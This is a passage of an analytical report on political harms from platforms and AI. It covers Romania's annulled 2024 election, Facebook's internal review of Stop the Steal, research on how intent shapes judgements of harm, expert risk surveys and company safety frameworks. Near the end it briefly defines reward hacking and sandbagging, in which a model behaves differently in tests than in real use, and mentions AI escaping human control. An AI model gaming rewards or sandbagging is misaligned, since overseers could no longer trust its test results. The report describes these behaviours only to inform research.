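| Organisers on Telegram direct supporters, while fake accounts add comments | Partly confirmed by TikTok; operator of the fake accounts not publicly established | TikTok, by limiting coordinated activity |
| TikTok recommends unlabelled political videos | Alleged by the intelligence service and under investigation; extra reach unknown | TikTok, by labelling them or changing its recommender; the authorities, by warning it earlier |
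| Some voters choose Georgescu because of what they saw | Number unknown | Journalists and rival candidates, by telling voters who he was |
| The court annuls the election | Established | The court, by weighing the evidence differently |

The evidence is weakest between the fourth and fifth steps. Investigators have learned a good deal about accounts and payments, but they cannot tell from these how many people changed their vote. Proof that Russia paid for the videos would fill in the first row but would not help answer that question.

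The pathway also includes people whom the usual labels leave out. Lefterescu (2026) reports in *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* that Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Austria asked for meetings with the big platforms before their 2024 elections. Romania asked only on 26 November, two days after the first round. The meetings were optional, and nobody knows whether an earlier one would have changed anything. But an earlier meeting was a possible precaution, and labelling the case "misuse" or "ordinary use" would not lead an investigator to ask about it.

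The paper acknowledges that choosing the hazard that starts a pathway is partly subjective. Someone who blames the attackers could start with a hidden campaign that exploited TikTok, while someone who blames TikTok could start with a recommender that could not tell organised enthusiasm from spontaneous enthusiasm. People who disagreed about the category can therefore still disagree about where the pathway starts. The paper also assigns no probabilities to its pathways, so they cannot show which intervention would have worked best.

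### The costs of more detail

Describing a case this fully takes time. If a coder needs five minutes to assign one label, labelling the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classified would take about 750 hours. If a pathway takes 40 minutes, writing one for every incident would take about 6,000 hours. Language models could draft much of this, but people would still need to check it, and many incident reports contain too little information to fill in a pathway. A sensible database might give every case several labels and reserve pathways for the few that are serious and well documented.

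Coders are also less likely to agree on a long description than on a short one. If two coders have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of the seven dimensions, they will agree on all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A single label with 90% agreement looks much more reliable, but coders may choose it for different reasons. Two coders might both classify Romania as misuse, one because of Peșchir's gifts and the other because of Russia. Measuring agreement separately for each dimension would show which ones coders cannot code consistently, probably including intent.

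The most serious drawback of describing a case as a six-step pathway, instead of giving it a single label that identifies who is responsible, is that everyone involved can blame someone else. TikTok can blame the fake accounts, the agency can blame the marketplace, and the authorities can blame TikTok. A regulator with limited staff may also find it easier to act on one clear accusation than on a diagram of the pathway.

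The law has dealt with this difficulty in other areas. In many countries, if several wrongdoers together cause a harm that cannot be divided between them, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them, who must then recover the others' shares. A factory that pollutes a river cannot avoid liability by showing that a second factory upstream did the same. The rule applies only to those who broke a duty, so the influencers would not be liable merely because their videos were part of the chain. A platform that had ignored clear warnings might be liable, even if the attackers were never caught.

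## What did Facebook miss by looking for fake accounts?

Georgescu's campaign in Romania drew on both fake accounts and genuine supporters. Four years earlier, Facebook had faced a movement made up mostly of genuine supporters. "Stop the Steal" spread the false claim that Donald Trump had won the US presidential election of 3 November 2020. On 6 January 2021, members of the movement were in the crowd that stormed the Capitol to prevent Congress from certifying the result.

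A Facebook task force then wrote an internal report on how the company had handled the movement. BuzzFeed News revealed the report in *Hindsight Is 20/20* in April 2021 and published the full text within days. The task force found that the company's rules had prepared staff for impostors but left them poorly equipped to deal with an organised network of real people.

### The rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour

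Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Facebook's term for networks that use fake accounts or other deception about who is acting. A year before the election, the company's head of cybersecurity policy wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) that most posts in manipulation campaigns are not provably false and "would in fact be acceptable political discourse if shared by authentic audiences". Facebook therefore acted on the deception, regardless of what the posts said. If a domestic campaign relied mainly on fake accounts, the company removed every account directly involved, including the real ones.

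This rule doesn't require moderators to decide which political claims are true, and it doesn't restrict ordinary campaigning. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) cites the researcher Shannon McGregor, who notes that campaigns routinely organise their supporters' activity on social media. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), published weeks before the election, said the company treated real users who boosted their posts with deceptive tactics more leniently, usually warning them first, partly because genuine activists can behave in much the same way.

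Facebook had other rules that applied to real people. It banned hate speech and incitement whoever posted them. Facebook (2020) also had a policy against militarised movements and "violence-inducing conspiracy networks", such as the pro-Trump conspiracy theory QAnon. Together, the rules worked roughly like this:

| | A single post, group or page | A whole network |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly fake accounts** | Rules on content, such as hate speech | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
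| **Mostly real accounts** | Rules on content, such as hate speech | Only movements and organisations that Facebook had linked to violence |

Most accounts in the Stop the Steal network were real, or "authentic" in Facebook's sense. Some of the people who ran its groups had ties to banned conspiracy networks or had broken Facebook's rules before, but the task force judged that the network was not directly organising violence or promoting militias.

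### From election night to the Capitol

Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, created the first Stop the Steal group on election night. It gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours, and its comments contained so much hate and incitement that Facebook's staff soon noticed it. The company removed the group on 5 November. Facebook's focus on fake accounts therefore did not stop it from acting quickly against one group of real people.

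Replacement groups sprang up under the same slogan and were harder to deal with. For a time, they made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook. Staff looked for signs that someone was coordinating them, but the early evidence was unclear. Staff also reviewed each group and page separately and could remove one only after it passed a threshold of violations. Most individual posts and comments broke no rule, even when hateful ones surrounded them.

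Two days after the riot, BuzzFeed News found 66 active Stop the Steal groups, the largest with 14,000 members. By then "Storm the Capitol" events were appearing across the country, and Facebook's staff finally recognised that the groups, pages and slogans belonged to one movement. But the company had classified the two slogans differently, which made it hard to count violations, or "strikes", against those involved. The task force blamed "seams between policy areas" for leaving each team to tackle its own part of the problem.

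Someone reviewing single posts could not have seen how many Stop the Steal groups had repeated violations. Facebook found at least five items that it classed as violence and incitement in nearly 43% of these groups, compared with 0.89% of all groups about political and social issues. Much of this gap may be due to size, because a busy group will reach five violations sooner than a quiet one.

### Who sent the invitations?

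The task force tried to work out how the groups had grown so fast. It found that 67% of joins came through invitations and about a third from people who joined by themselves. Just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations, and each of these "super-inviters" had invited more than 500 people. But 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten. (BuzzFeed News' first article credited the 67% to 137 super-inviters, but in the full text it covers invitations from everyone.)

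If all invitations were equally likely to succeed, super-inviters accounted for about 20% of joins (30% of 67%) and other inviters for about 47%.

These figures do not fit a covert operation, in which the people at the centre pretend to be someone else. The movement's leaders promoted the slogan openly at rallies and in the media. The largest group had 137 super-inviters, of whom 88 also ran other Stop the Steal groups. Of the 137, 125 had probably hidden where they lived, which is a form of deception but does not make a real person's account fake.

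The growth was not purely spontaneous either. The super-inviters sent 100 times their proportionate share of invitations. Half of the people who had invited more than 100 others had recently interacted with one another. This does not prove they had a plan, because supporters of the same cause naturally talk to each other. A few enthusiasts also do most of the recruiting for many harmless causes. The task force gave no comparable figures for harmless groups that had grown as quickly, so it is hard to judge how unusual these inviters were.

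The task force acknowledged that a human rights movement might use the same methods. It treated rapid growth as a warning sign only when combined with hate, incitement or similar signals.

The task force's report concluded that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". The phrase describes a network that does harm as a whole, although most of its members are real people and most of their posts are allowed. The task force wanted to define coordination more broadly because many users had adopted the slogan without taking orders from anyone.

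A label based on intent would have been no easier to apply. Some members may have been like the resident who shares the rumour to bring a crowd to the hostel, and others like the frightened neighbour who believes it and wants to warn people, but they were in the same groups and used the same slogan.

### Frightened people and protected speech

The task force also said that Facebook hesitated because, in the days after the election, staff could not easily distinguish a coordinated attempt to discredit the result from free expression by people who "were afraid and confused and deserved our empathy". The task force regarded each person's speech as protected, though it thought the movement as a whole did harm.

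The US Constitution does not require Facebook, a private company, to carry anyone's posts. But if Facebook removes people because of the network they belong to, it will silence many who have broken no rules. Only a small fraction of the 300,000 people who joined the first group could have taken part in the riot.

Critics thought Facebook should have recognised the movement much sooner. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, found it remarkable that staff had been unsure whether the movement was coordinated, since outsiders had identified it without the company's data on private groups. Joan Donovan, then research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, said that "everybody knew" something like Stop the Steal was coming. Trump's adviser Roger Stone had used the phrase in 2016. Donovan also criticised the company for using inauthenticity as the test for whether to act. These criticisms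 make Facebook's failure harder to excuse, but they do not settle what it should have done about members who had only said they were worried about the count.

### Slowing a movement down

The task force wanted more options between doing nothing and removing a group. Facebook had already tried several:

- It limited each person to 100 invitations a day, after groups opposed to pandemic restrictions had grown rapidly.
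- During Stop the Steal's growth, it added a limit of 30 an hour for some users who were adding new friends to new groups.
- It temporarily restricted some features for super-inviters and heavy posters from groups that it had removed.
- It restricted groups that many people joined after the company had closed their previous one.

An invitation limit can apply to everyone, so nobody has to decide whether an account is authentic or what its owner intends. A lifetime limit of ten invitations per group would not have affected the 82% of inviters who invited fewer than ten people, but it would have stopped anyone from inviting 500. Facebook's daily limit was much looser and still let a user invite 500 people in five days. The task force admitted that the groups grew substantially despite the limits.

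Softer measures also do less damage to groups flagged by mistake. Suppose 1,000 political groups are growing quickly and 20 of them are dangerous. A system that catches 90% of the dangerous groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 dangerous groups and 49 harmless ones. Removing all 67 would mostly punish innocent people. Slowing their invitations for a week would be easier to justify, though it could still ruin a peaceful march planned for that weekend.

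### Could another rule have prevented the riot?

The evidence comes from one retrospective by Facebook staff. The company said the document was "not a definitive report" and that other teams were still studying what had happened. A spokesperson later said the task force had shared it with the whole company by mistake. Its origin is not in doubt, however. According to NPR (2021), the whistleblower Frances Haugen included it in her disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress a redacted copy.

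The task force reviewed the data after the riot, so earlier warning signs may have looked clearer than they were. It measured growth, language and contacts on Facebook, but not which members travelled to Washington or why. Kremer and her mother also held rallies on a bus tour of the country, and Trump called on the crowd to march to the Capitol. People might have gone there even if Facebook had removed every Stop the Steal group in November.

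Facebook's response to the Patriot Party, an attempt to found a new party for Trump, was the closest thing to a test. The task force says that the company applied what it had learned from Stop the Steal and stopped the new movement before it could spread. But the Patriot Party had weaker backing from the start, because Stop the Steal's well-known leaders did not necessarily want to abandon the Republicans. Only 1.1% of people in the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it later acted against. The new party might have failed even if Facebook had done nothing. The two movements also competed for supporters, so the task force suspected that action against Stop the Steal may have helped the Patriot Party.

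The report shows that Facebook's staff had no rule for treating a network of mostly real people as one case, but it cannot show that such a rule would have prevented the violence.

### Coordinated social harm

Facebook filled part of the gap in September 2021, when Gleicher (2021) announced a policy on "coordinated social harm" in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*. The policy covers tightly organised networks of mainly authentic users who repeatedly break the company's rules. Gleicher argued that such a network can do far more harm than any single post or account in it. The policy allowed staff to disable the core of a network or reduce its reach.

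The company first used the policy against accounts tied to Querdenken, a German movement that opposed pandemic restrictions and had links to violence. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network* (2021) reports that Cliff Lampe, a Michigan professor, welcomed the change and compared the old approach to stamping on cockroaches when there are always more. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removals had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own standards.

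The new policy might have covered Stop the Steal's super-inviters if they had repeatedly broken the rules. It would have been much harder to apply to the rest of the movement, because most of its posts were allowed and most of its members were only loosely connected to the leaders. Facebook could now act against organised rule-breakers who used their real names, but its rules still did not cover most of what the task force, using a wider definition, called coordinated authentic harm.

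### Meta's rules in 2025 and 2026

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still treats false identity as the defining feature of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a simpler rule, partly to protect real communities that covert operators had infiltrated. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* no longer limits the term to operators who mainly seek to manipulate public debate. It also drops an explicit ban on using inauthentic accounts to mislead people about how popular something is, although other Meta rules may still cover this.

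Meta had already relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta deleted a sentence saying that hate speech may in some cases promote offline violence. The task force's reasoning about Stop the Steal was similar. Meta also began relying more on users to report hateful posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. User reports are likely to work badly in a private group whose members agree with one another, because few of them will want to complain.

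In March 2026, Meta moved its rule on violence-inducing conspiracy networks into its policy on violence and incitement (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). It now removes QAnon and Antifa content when that content also contains signs of a threat. Moderators are therefore looking at the individual post again, whereas the task force had wanted them to look at the network. The Intercept (2026) points out that antifa is not an actual group, and that Trump had ordered its designation as a domestic terrorist organisation six months earlier. Meta can still act against some organised real users, because its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy covers entities that prepare or advocate violence, even if they have not yet committed any.

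Meta has meanwhile handed much of its moderation to AI. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June 2026 language models had replaced people in about half of review requests. On 17 October the company suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action to encourage early voting. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected someone using a Claude tool to read profiles and posts.

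Meta has since called the suspension an error. If the first explanation was right, its systems reacted to the kind of sudden activity that the task force recommended watching for in 2021. The task force had paired that signal with evidence of hate or incitement, because a peaceful movement is also likely to post a lot on the day of its biggest protest.

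## Do intended harms get more attention than unintended ones?

Facebook had a rule against networks of impostors long before it had one against networks of real people who repeatedly broke its rules. One possible explanation is that people take a harm more seriously when somebody intended it. Psychologists have found this tendency in ordinary people and in judges. The main survey of AI experts shows little sign of it, and the evidence from the records of companies and researchers is mixed.

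### How intent changes estimates of damage

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people think a deliberate harm did more damage than an identical accidental one. Knobe's chairman experiment tested the reverse and showed that a bad outcome can change people's judgement of intent.

Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes a series of studies in which participants judged intended harms to be worse than unintended ones, although the damage was the same. In one study, 80 people read about a chief executive who made a bad investment, by accident in one version of the story and on purpose in the other. Across the series, participants judged intended harms to be worse whether they gave a general impression or an estimate in money. They also did so when they had an incentive to be accurate, so they were probably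 not exaggerating just to show disapproval.

Ames and Fiske concluded that a wish to blame someone "fully mediated" the effect, meaning that once they accounted for how much participants wanted to blame the person responsible, his intent no longer helped predict participants' damage estimates.

The desire to blame is hard to measure. Psychologists had usually inferred it from how blameworthy people said someone was, but a person can conclude that an executive deserves blame without having wanted to reach that conclusion. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), Ames and Fiske borrowed methods from animal research to measure the motivation more directly. Their second experiment recorded how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going.

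Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and a control group, who rated how harmful various actions were from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional harms as more harmful than accidental ones, even though the two sets of stories covered an equivalent range of harms. The effect was large (η² = 0.51), with intent accounting for about half of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harms lower than the control group did but intentional harms about the same.

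This study was not a direct replication of Ames and Fiske's work. Participants rated how harmful an action was, and some may reasonably have counted malice as part of the harm.

The same doubt applies to harms that depend on what an act means. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm done when someone used elements of another group's culture. The average rating was 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.32 when the intentions were good and 2.99 in a control condition. The higher rating for bad intentions is not necessarily a mistake, because mockery can hurt more than clumsy admiration.

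Some political harms are also greater when they are deliberate. If the townspeople learn that a foreign operator planted the rumour about the hostel, they may start to suspect every local account they read. An honest neighbour's mistake would not have that effect. The windows cost the same to replace in both cases, but the loss of trust may be greater when the rumour was a lie.

### When intent is a good reason to worry

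Intent can also matter because a person who wants to cause harm may try again. Suppose a riot costs £1 million and there is a probability *p* that each riot leads to another of the same kind. The expected total cost is:

£1 million ÷ (1 − *p*)

If the operator is still free and *p* is 60%, the expected total is £2.5 million. If a neighbour's mistake has a 10% chance of leading to another riot, the expected total is about £1.1 million. A government would be right to pay more attention to the operator, even though the first riot did the same damage in both cases.

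The advantage disappears if the platform keeps the ranking rule that spread the neighbour's mistake. Other residents will mishear other conversations, and *p* might be 60% in that case too. Intent is a useful clue to whether a harm will recur, but an unintended harm can recur just as persistently as a deliberate one if the product that spread it doesn't change.

Foreign operators can also adapt to a platform's new filter by studying it and looking for a way round it, which a frightened resident passing on a rumour will not do. Defences against operators therefore need constant revision, but this does not always justify spending more on them. If a filter blocks 80 of every 100 planted rumours and operators get 50 of those 80 through by another route, it prevents only 30. A measure that costs the same and stops 50 rumours spread by honest mistake would do more good, assuming each rumour does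 equal damage.

None of this explains Ames and Fiske's results, because their participants were estimating damage that had already happened. Someone who rightly fears that a saboteur will attack again can still overestimate the damage he has already done.

It is less certain that these experiments explain public policy. Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* quotes Ames and Fiske's view that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism when some of the money would do more good against malnutrition or global warming. They suggest that intentional harms might attract more funding partly because intent makes the damage look bigger. But their participants estimated damage and did not allocate budgets. Terrorists also adapt and strike again, which may explain part of the extra spending.

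### What the experts rated

AI specialists might be less prone to this effect than the public, or they might have better reasons for worrying about deliberate harm. The best available evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, with three anonymous rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

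The experts considered the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. For example, an expert who put 50 points on level 3 and 50 on level 4 gave an average severity of 3.5. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

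If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts expected these five risks to be the most severe:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

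Of the five risks rated most severe, only weapons and cyberattacks are deliberate by definition, while false information is inadvertent. Deliberate disinformation, which the study groups with surveillance and influence, was not in the top five, so its average severity was no higher than 3.44. The experts therefore did not rate deliberate disinformation as more severe than inadvertent false information.

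The order of the five is uncertain, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophe caused by false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put that chance at between 5% and 10%.

The study also asked participants to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The results for the three information risks look slightly different from the severity ratings:

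| Risk | Intent in the definition | Experts in the area | Average severity | Chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Unintended | 71 | 3.44 | At most 21.6% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Deliberate | 96 | At most 3.44 | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Not specified | 112 | At most 3.44 | 21.6% |

Deliberate disinformation ranked third among the concerns, and the loss of consensus reality tied for fourth. They were half a percentage point apart, which is about one person out of 272, so the gap is too small to show a preference for intended harms.

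Comparing the severity and concern columns is also risky, because only experts in an area rated its severity, while everyone could choose from the full list of concerns. If the 71 specialists in false information were unusually pessimistic, their subject would look more severe than disinformation even if it were not. The researchers acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they work on.

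There is one faint sign of extra concern about deliberate harm. Two of the five most common concerns, weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and disinformation, were deliberate by definition, compared with one of the five most severe risks. The change in respondents could easily explain this difference of one item.

The experts' comments also suggest that they did not separate the categories. One expert chose the loss of consensus reality as a top concern, explaining that people were already "weaponizing" AI-enabled misinformation in elections. That choice would count as concern about a category with no stated intent, although the expert was worried about deliberate deception.

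The severity scale may have been harder to use for unintended political harm. Its examples of minor and substantial damage to democracy include election interference, misinformation campaigns and voter suppression, all of which require planning. An expert who expected voters to lose trust gradually, without anyone intending it, would have found no similar example below the catastrophic level, which includes a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that experts may have found it easier to picture the thresholds for security risks than for gradual social changes. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered their ratings.

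Intent made little difference to whom the experts held responsible. For nearly all the risks, including both malicious use and failures of the systems themselves, they gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Research papers

Surveys record what people think is important, but institutions may act differently. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords on areas where deployed systems could do serious harm, including medicine and finance. Only 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers fell into these areas.

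Three groups of keywords bear on political harm. The counts credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors.

| Keywords | Intent | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors | Unintended | 28 | 24 |
| Misinformation, disinformation, phishing and spam | Mixed, often deliberate | 53 | 8 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addictiveness and reward hacking | Mixed | 16 | 6 |

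(Reward hacking occurs when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.)

The companies published three times as many papers on errors as on misinformation and related deception. At least among these companies, this counts against the theory that institutions give more attention to deliberate harms. The universities, however, published almost twice as many papers on misinformation and deception as on errors. But the misinformation group could include papers about honest mistakes as well as papers about state propaganda, so the table cannot show how much attention intended and unintended harms each received.

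The search also missed much of the research on social instability. The keywords did not include "polarisation", "election" or "trust", and the sample concentrated on systems that generate text, so it would have excluded most studies of how feeds rank posts. Even where the keywords fit, anyone who looked only at safety papers would have missed most of the misinformation group, because only 38% of its papers counted as safety and reliability research.

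Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They found that ethics researchers had long studied injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. This division differs from the one between intended and unintended harm. A biased hiring system and an AI system that escapes human control can both do damage that no person wanted, but ethics researchers would usually study the first and safety researchers the second.

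The two fields rarely discuss each other's positions in any depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4% of the papers in a category they call "disengagement". They warn that when researchers work separately, problems that belong to both fields can go unaddressed. A feed that gradually increases hostility might be one of them, since it harms particular groups now and could also weaken a whole country's institutions.

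### Company reports, tests and official documents

Strauss and colleagues make the clearest claim that companies give more attention to intended harms. They write that companies' occasional risk disclosures focus "almost exclusively" on malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that may be just as harmful. They support this with four citations but do not count disclosures. One of the four is an Anthropic report on malicious uses of Claude, which would be expected to focus on misuse.

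By contrast, the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied covered system failures, which are unintended, far more often than harms to social systems, whether deliberate or not. A company may therefore tell the public about the propagandists it has banned and warn investors about faulty products, but say little to either about polarisation.

Publicity does not necessarily lead to research either. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic had documented networks of political bots run with Claude, but they argue that research on safeguards after release had not grown in proportion. Only four papers in their database dealt with moderation and filtering.

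Safety tests leave a similar gap. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify papers on testing and evaluation. They estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with how systems behave after release, although both models left many papers unclassified. Slow changes in political attitudes can appear only after people have used a system for some time, so pre-release tests are likely to miss them. These tests can also miss new kinds of misuse.

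MIT researchers have built an AI Governance Map that covers more than 1,000 laws and official guidance documents, according to MIT Sloan. They also plan to examine whether companies' responses match the experts' concerns. Counting the documents that mention disinformation and those that mention inadvertent falsehoods would be a useful start. But a line in a national strategy and a crime punishable by prison might each count as one mention, so the researchers would also need to record whether each document is binding and who enforces it.

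### Three explanations

Where deliberate harms do get more attention, the reason could be a bias about intent, like the one in the psychology experiments. That would justify moving resources towards unintended harms. Deliberate harms could also be easier to measure, which would justify finding better ways to measure unintended ones. Or deliberate harms could do more damage, in which case the extra attention may be right.

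Safety testing may well focus more on intended harms because they are easier to measure. A tester can ask a chatbot for propaganda 1,000 times and count the refusals in a day. Finding out whether ordinary conversations with the chatbot make voters more hostile would take hundreds of people and several weeks. Strauss and colleagues point out that someone has to label the items in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in advance, which limits the test to what researchers already know how to measure.

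If ease of measurement drives attention, factual errors should get plenty of it even though they are unintended, because researchers can test for them by asking questions with known answers. Slow political effects should get little. A bias about intent would not predict this difference. The company papers fit the pattern, but they also fit a commercial explanation, since customers complain when a chatbot invents facts or writes broken code, but seldom because it has made other people angrier.

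Commercial interests could also make companies emphasise misuse in public. A company that reports banning a propagandist can blame a customer, but one that reports polarisation has to blame its own product. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and legal reasons to keep evidence of their own products' harms private. A company could therefore publish more about intended harms than unintended ones even if none of its staff overestimated the damage from misuse.

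The severity explanation is the hardest to test, because researchers have no reliable estimate of how much either kind of harm has contributed to unrest. The experiments on feeds measured small changes in individuals, and the counts of covert operations are weak evidence of their effects. The Delphi ratings are informed opinions, so they could reflect the same bias that researchers want to detect.

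### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could test the first two explanations by asking people who set priorities, such as grant-makers, officials and designers of safety tests, to divide £10 million between two invented problems. For each problem, the researchers would randomly vary whether anyone intended the harm, how much damage it did, how easy it was to measure and how likely it was to recur. Varying several features at once, as conjoint experiments do, makes it hard for participants to guess which one the researchers care about.

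The results would measure every influence on the same scale, in pounds. If participants allocated an average of £1.5 million more to a harm when it was deliberate, with the damage, evidence and risk of recurrence held equal, that would suggest a bias about intent. If changing the type of evidence shifted £2 million and changing intent shifted nothing, ease of measurement would be the better explanation. Participants would need to be told the chance of recurrence, since they might otherwise assume that a deliberate attacker would return.

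People may behave differently with real budgets, so researchers should also look at incidents whose apparent cause changed. Some look like accidents until investigators find a culprit, while others look like attacks and turn out to be mistakes. The damage already done stays the same, so researchers could count the papers, safety tests and proposed rules that each incident prompted before and after the discovery.

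In a hypothetical case, attention to newly exposed attacks rises from 10 items a year to 16, while attention to similar incidents with no new findings rises from 10 to 13. The three extra items could be due to the discovery of intent or to the evidence found with it, such as account records and messages, which makes the case easier to study. Incidents that turned out to be mistakes can help separate these explanations, because investigators gathered new evidence about those too. If attention rises just as much after an apparent attack proves to be an accident, the evidence is probably the reason, but if attention falls, intent probably matters.

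Neither study would establish which harms are worse. For that, researchers would need to measure damage without relying on people's impressions, for example by changing how a feed ranks posts across whole regions and comparing later levels of hostility and violence. They would also need equally good estimates of the damage from covert operations, which would be hard to get because the organisers are unlikely to cooperate.

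## Which political risks do company frameworks and laws cover?

Surveys and paper counts show what people pay attention to, but company frameworks and laws determine what companies have to do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, examined how far both cover different kinds of risk. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to check the developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They propose four categories of risk for the auditors and compare them with the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, with two American state laws, and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

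| Risk | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

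Brundage and colleagues use "emergent social phenomena" for risks that come from the interaction between people and AI and fit neither misuse nor unintended behaviour. Their examples are addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm, which mainly injure individual users, though the definition also seems to cover a chatbot that slowly makes voters more hostile. They put large-scale disinformation under misuse. They leave structural risks out of their design because they concentrate on harms that someone can link directly to a company's action or inaction, but they don't oppose auditing structural risks.

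The table therefore can't show whether any of these rules covers polarisation. Version B of the rumour, in which a ranked feed spreads an honest mistake, falls outside the scheme because a ranking model is not general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. A gradual loss of trust would probably not have appeared among the 300, because such databases are more likely to record sudden harms.

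Audits may also miss political risks that company policies and laws leave out. The proposed auditors would judge a company by its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. If none of these mentions polarisation, the auditors have no standard for assessing it.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company rated each risk from "low" to "critical". The critical level for persuasion, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interest. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" for any of the four risks after safeguards.

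OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. It states that persuasion does not fit, without specifying which criteria it fails, but one can apply them:

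- Plausible: there must be a causal path to severe harm. Propaganda may have contributed to mass killing in Myanmar, so a path is at least conceivable.
- Measurable: tests must closely track the potential for the harm. Experiments can measure a change in opinion, but not how many riots or lost elections would follow.
- Severe: the harm must reach the threshold. A stolen election might kill nobody and have no clear price.
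- Net new: the outcome must have been impossible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Propaganda is old, but cheap individual conversations with millions of voters are new.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm at once or be unable to prevent it later. Most persuasion fades, and courts can order a new election, though lost trust may take years to return.

Persuasion is most likely to fail the criteria for severity and speed, neither of which mentions intent. A covert campaign that swung an election could fail them as easily as a popular chatbot that accidentally made voters hostile. Because the threshold excludes most political harm, whether or not it is intended, OpenAI's decision is poor evidence that the company neglects unintended harm in particular.

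Intent matters more in the replacement rules. OpenAI now relies on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. The ban and the investigations deal with what customers do. The company also says that it studies its models' persuasive effects and bias in its products, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cites its work on standards and state laws for recording where digital content came from as examples of its contribution. Such records could expose a fake video, but they would not prevent a chatbot from giving a slanted answer to someone who asks a question in good faith.

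The timing of the checks also changed. Tracked risks require tests before release and can stop a launch, whereas investigators usually ban customers after they have used the product. In 2025, OpenAI created a middle level called Research Categories for capabilities that need more study before the company can measure them rigorously. It left out persuasion but included nuclear risks and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use.

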